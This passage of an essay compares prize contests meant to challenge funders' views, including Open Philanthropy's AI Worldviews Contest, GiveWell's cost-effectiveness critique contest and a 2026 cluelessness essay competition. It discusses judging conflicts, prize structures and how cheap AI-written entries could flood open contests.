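Beckstead suggested that entrants take their work to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, which opened in March 2023. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that it drew 135 submissions. A panel of Open Philanthropy staff judged them by how much they could inform a panelist's thinking about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. An essay could do this by shifting an estimate, clarifying a concept or identifying what a disagreement depends on.

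Six essays won a total of $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. One argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly jump, and a third that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. The winners were generally less worried about AI than the judges, but Schukraft did not think the essays had changed the judges' views "a ton". The judges were looking for the best challenges to their views, and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

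Readers could not tell from the list of winners which arguments had persuaded anybody. For example, Alex Bates's winning essay combined people's estimates of AI risk by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, this gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. Commenters disagreed about which average was right, and Jaime Sevilla thought the essay's more serious mistake was to treat the steps towards a catastrophe as independent. The judges may have known all this and still found the essay useful, but the announcement doesn't explain individual awards.

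The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal to the interest-rate essay but had not thought of entering it in the contest. A prize for challenging the funder attracts challenges but may give nobody a reason to submit replies to them.

The largest award, $75,000, went to work that nobody had submitted. Open Philanthropy gave it to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called the report the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but soon afterwards it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

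### What GiveWell changed

GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how much good charities do per dollar, ran a narrower contest in 2022. Its estimates are also hard to check, because nobody can see which children would have died without a programme. GiveWell invited people to find flaws in its published cost-effectiveness models, asked for critiques that would change a result by at least about 10%, and excluded arguments that rested on intuition alone. At least one experienced GiveWell researcher would read each entry and judge its clarity, accuracy, importance and chance of changing where money went.

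GiveWell received 49 entries that met its criteria. It gave two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. One first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of GiveWell's water chlorination model, which GiveWell expected to change the model's estimate by very roughly 5% to 10%. The other went to Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell was ignoring the "optimizer's curse". A funder that picks the programmes with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high, so uncertain programmes get too much money. A contest has the same problem, since the top entry tends to be one that the judges overrated.

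GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* concluded that GiveWell was already mostly dealing with the curse by adjusting its inputs sceptically. GiveWell planned to do this more consistently and to make sensitivity checks a routine part of its research. It did not expect the contest to add or remove any recommended charity, but one of its researchers recorded 100 separate suggestions and tracked which ones deserved more work, and the entries exposed a probable calculation error. Some entrants proposed changes that GiveWell had already made, because those changes were hidden in its spreadsheets.

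The critique with the largest expected effect predated the contest and inspired it. The Happier Lives Institute had argued that the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell expected this argument to cut its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, which would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000.

GiveWell could report its changes in percentages because entrants were criticising a published spreadsheet, where a researcher can enter a proposed correction and see how the result changes. Open Philanthropy's judges instead had to decide how far an essay on evolution should move a personal probability. A funder who wanted criticism of niplav's estimate would do better with GiveWell's approach, since niplav's code is also public.

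### When a judge wrote the argument under attack

The funders' staff had a stake in the views they were judging. In 2026 a smaller contest went further and put the person whose argument was in dispute on the panel. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that our evidence about the distant future is too poor to show which of our actions would make the world better overall. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered $5,000 for the three best responses and up to $50,000 for one that solved the problem or refuted the argument. The judges were DiGiovanni, his collaborator on related work Jesse Clifton, and the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Clifton is the grants director at Macroscopic Ventures, which paid for the prizes.

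A commenter asked whether this would muddle the judges' incentives. The organiser agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal, but said these people combined good judgment and expertise with a willingness to put in the time, and that other experts had not been available. The organiser added that Mogensen had played no part in DiGiovanni's argument.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. DiGiovanni knows which objections are old and would notice a misreading that an outsider might miss. Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), in *AMA*, also invited entrants to question DiGiovanni before the deadline, which gave those entrants a better chance than the Future Fund's of finding out what to attack. But an author may honestly underrate a good objection, and one independent judge out of three can't outvote the other two.

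The contest received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges withheld the $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges published their reasons. The first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who argued that even someone with very vague probabilities can rule out some actions. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one set of probabilities and 0 under another, and B is worth 0 and 10. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 5 under both, so it beats an action that is worth 4 under both. Clifton called this a "really neat argument" but thought that the actions it did not rule out had too little support to outweigh other moral considerations. DiGiovanni reported that another winning essay had moved him towards the theory it defended, which is some evidence against the suspicion that he could not be persuaded.

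Readers can examine those reasons, but they can't know whether an independent panel would have paid the $50,000. The organisers could have let people with no published position decide, after DiGiovanni had written a reply to each finalist. Hiding entrants' names would also have helped. Magnus Vinding, one of the winners, knew all three judges and entered under a pseudonym for fairness. The organisers admitted they had not considered this precaution.

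### Paying for something other than first place

The average amount per entry shows what an entrant could expect from these contests before considering her own chances.

| Contest | Entries | Paid to entrants | Average per entry | Share who got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | $1,667 | 96% |
| GiveWell, 2022 | 49 | $99,500 | $2,031 | 0% |
| Cluelessness essays, 2026 | 76 | $5,500 | $72 | 96% |

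Few people would spend a month on an essay for an average of $72, or for a 4% chance of winning anything. A contest that pays only the top few therefore attracts people who already have an essay, care about the subject or want to be noticed. GiveWell's $500 prizes lowered the risk of earning nothing, and its entrants included health economists, students and people from unrelated fields. Small prizes can also pay for the discussion that large prizes discourage. The week the cluelessness essays appeared, the organisers offered $2,000 for comments, in multiples of $100 (Tremlett 2026, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*).

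FLF's contest pays entries for reaching a standard. Under its *Judging Criteria*, a real but mild improvement on existing methods earns $5,000 to $15,000, and a transformative one earns up to $50,000. Several entries can earn the same amount, and the pool can grow if many entries are strong. So entrants have less reason to hide what they know from one another or to gamble on a startling claim, but the organiser can't know the total cost in advance.

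A bounty for each error attracts people who like reading code, such as the two critics the AI 2027 forecasters paid $500 each. It works best when anyone can confirm the error quickly. On niplav's program, it would have paid someone for running the tests and finding the one that fails. It would pay nothing for pointing out that the range for ordinary growth has no source, which matters far more but is not an error. An organiser could scale the bounty by how far a correction moves the result, but then finding the failing test would earn nothing, and pointing out the missing AI winter, which moves the result by 4%, would earn very little.

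Flat fees and salaries suit work nobody would do on the chance of a prize. They give people no reason to exaggerate, and no financial reason to do more than the job requires, so the organiser has to choose people who care about the answer. In 2023, GiveWell's staff critically reviewed its four top charities. Clark (2025), in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reports that they found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell thought these could add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million. The staff knew the models well and had time to study them, which may explain why GiveWell expected larger changes from their review than from the contest.

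Funders pay grants before the work starts, so grants can support projects that take years, such as a tournament with 169 participants. Grants go mostly to people the funder already trusts, and a grantee who hopes for another may hesitate to tell the funder it is wrong. The tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best challenge to its views took place before its grants to the institute.

### Entries that cost $30

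Cheap AI-written entries make it worthwhile to submit many more entries to open contests. If all entries had an equal chance of winning a $20,000 prize and each took $1,000 worth of work, people would keep entering until there were about 20 entries. If each cost $30, there would be about 670, and judges spending 75 minutes on each would need more than 800 hours.

Both of those smaller figures come from AI critiques of GiveWell's research. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes using language models to look for weaknesses in its work on six kinds of grant. The models raised several points worth investigating, such as whether better housing explains some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell credits to bed nets. Researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the output for each programme. According to an outsider's post, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations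 aren't a model problem*, only 15% to 30% of the critiques were useful. The outsider then built a rival system, and the post puts the cost of its first trial at about $30. GiveWell replied that it had since built a better system of its own.

An organiser can therefore run such a system before opening a contest, publish what it finds and pay only for points that are not on the list. Judges will still need to read the remaining entries. The cluelessness competition let entrants use AI however they liked but warned that AI-written text would very probably make an essay ineligible, because the argument would be bad. The rules still promised first place to an AI-written essay if it was the best. Judges would consider only entries that showed a clear grasp of DiGiovanni's argument, but this requirement becomes less useful as a screen as models get better at summarising arguments.

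GiveWell's limit of three entries per person would help only if the organiser could tell who was behind each entry. A refundable deposit doesn't require knowing that. A $50 deposit on each entry, returned if the entry passes a first reading, would raise the cost of a hopeless entry from $30 to $80, and the $20,000 prize would then attract about 250 of them. The deposit would also put off honest newcomers who can't afford to lose $50 or don't trust the judges to return it.
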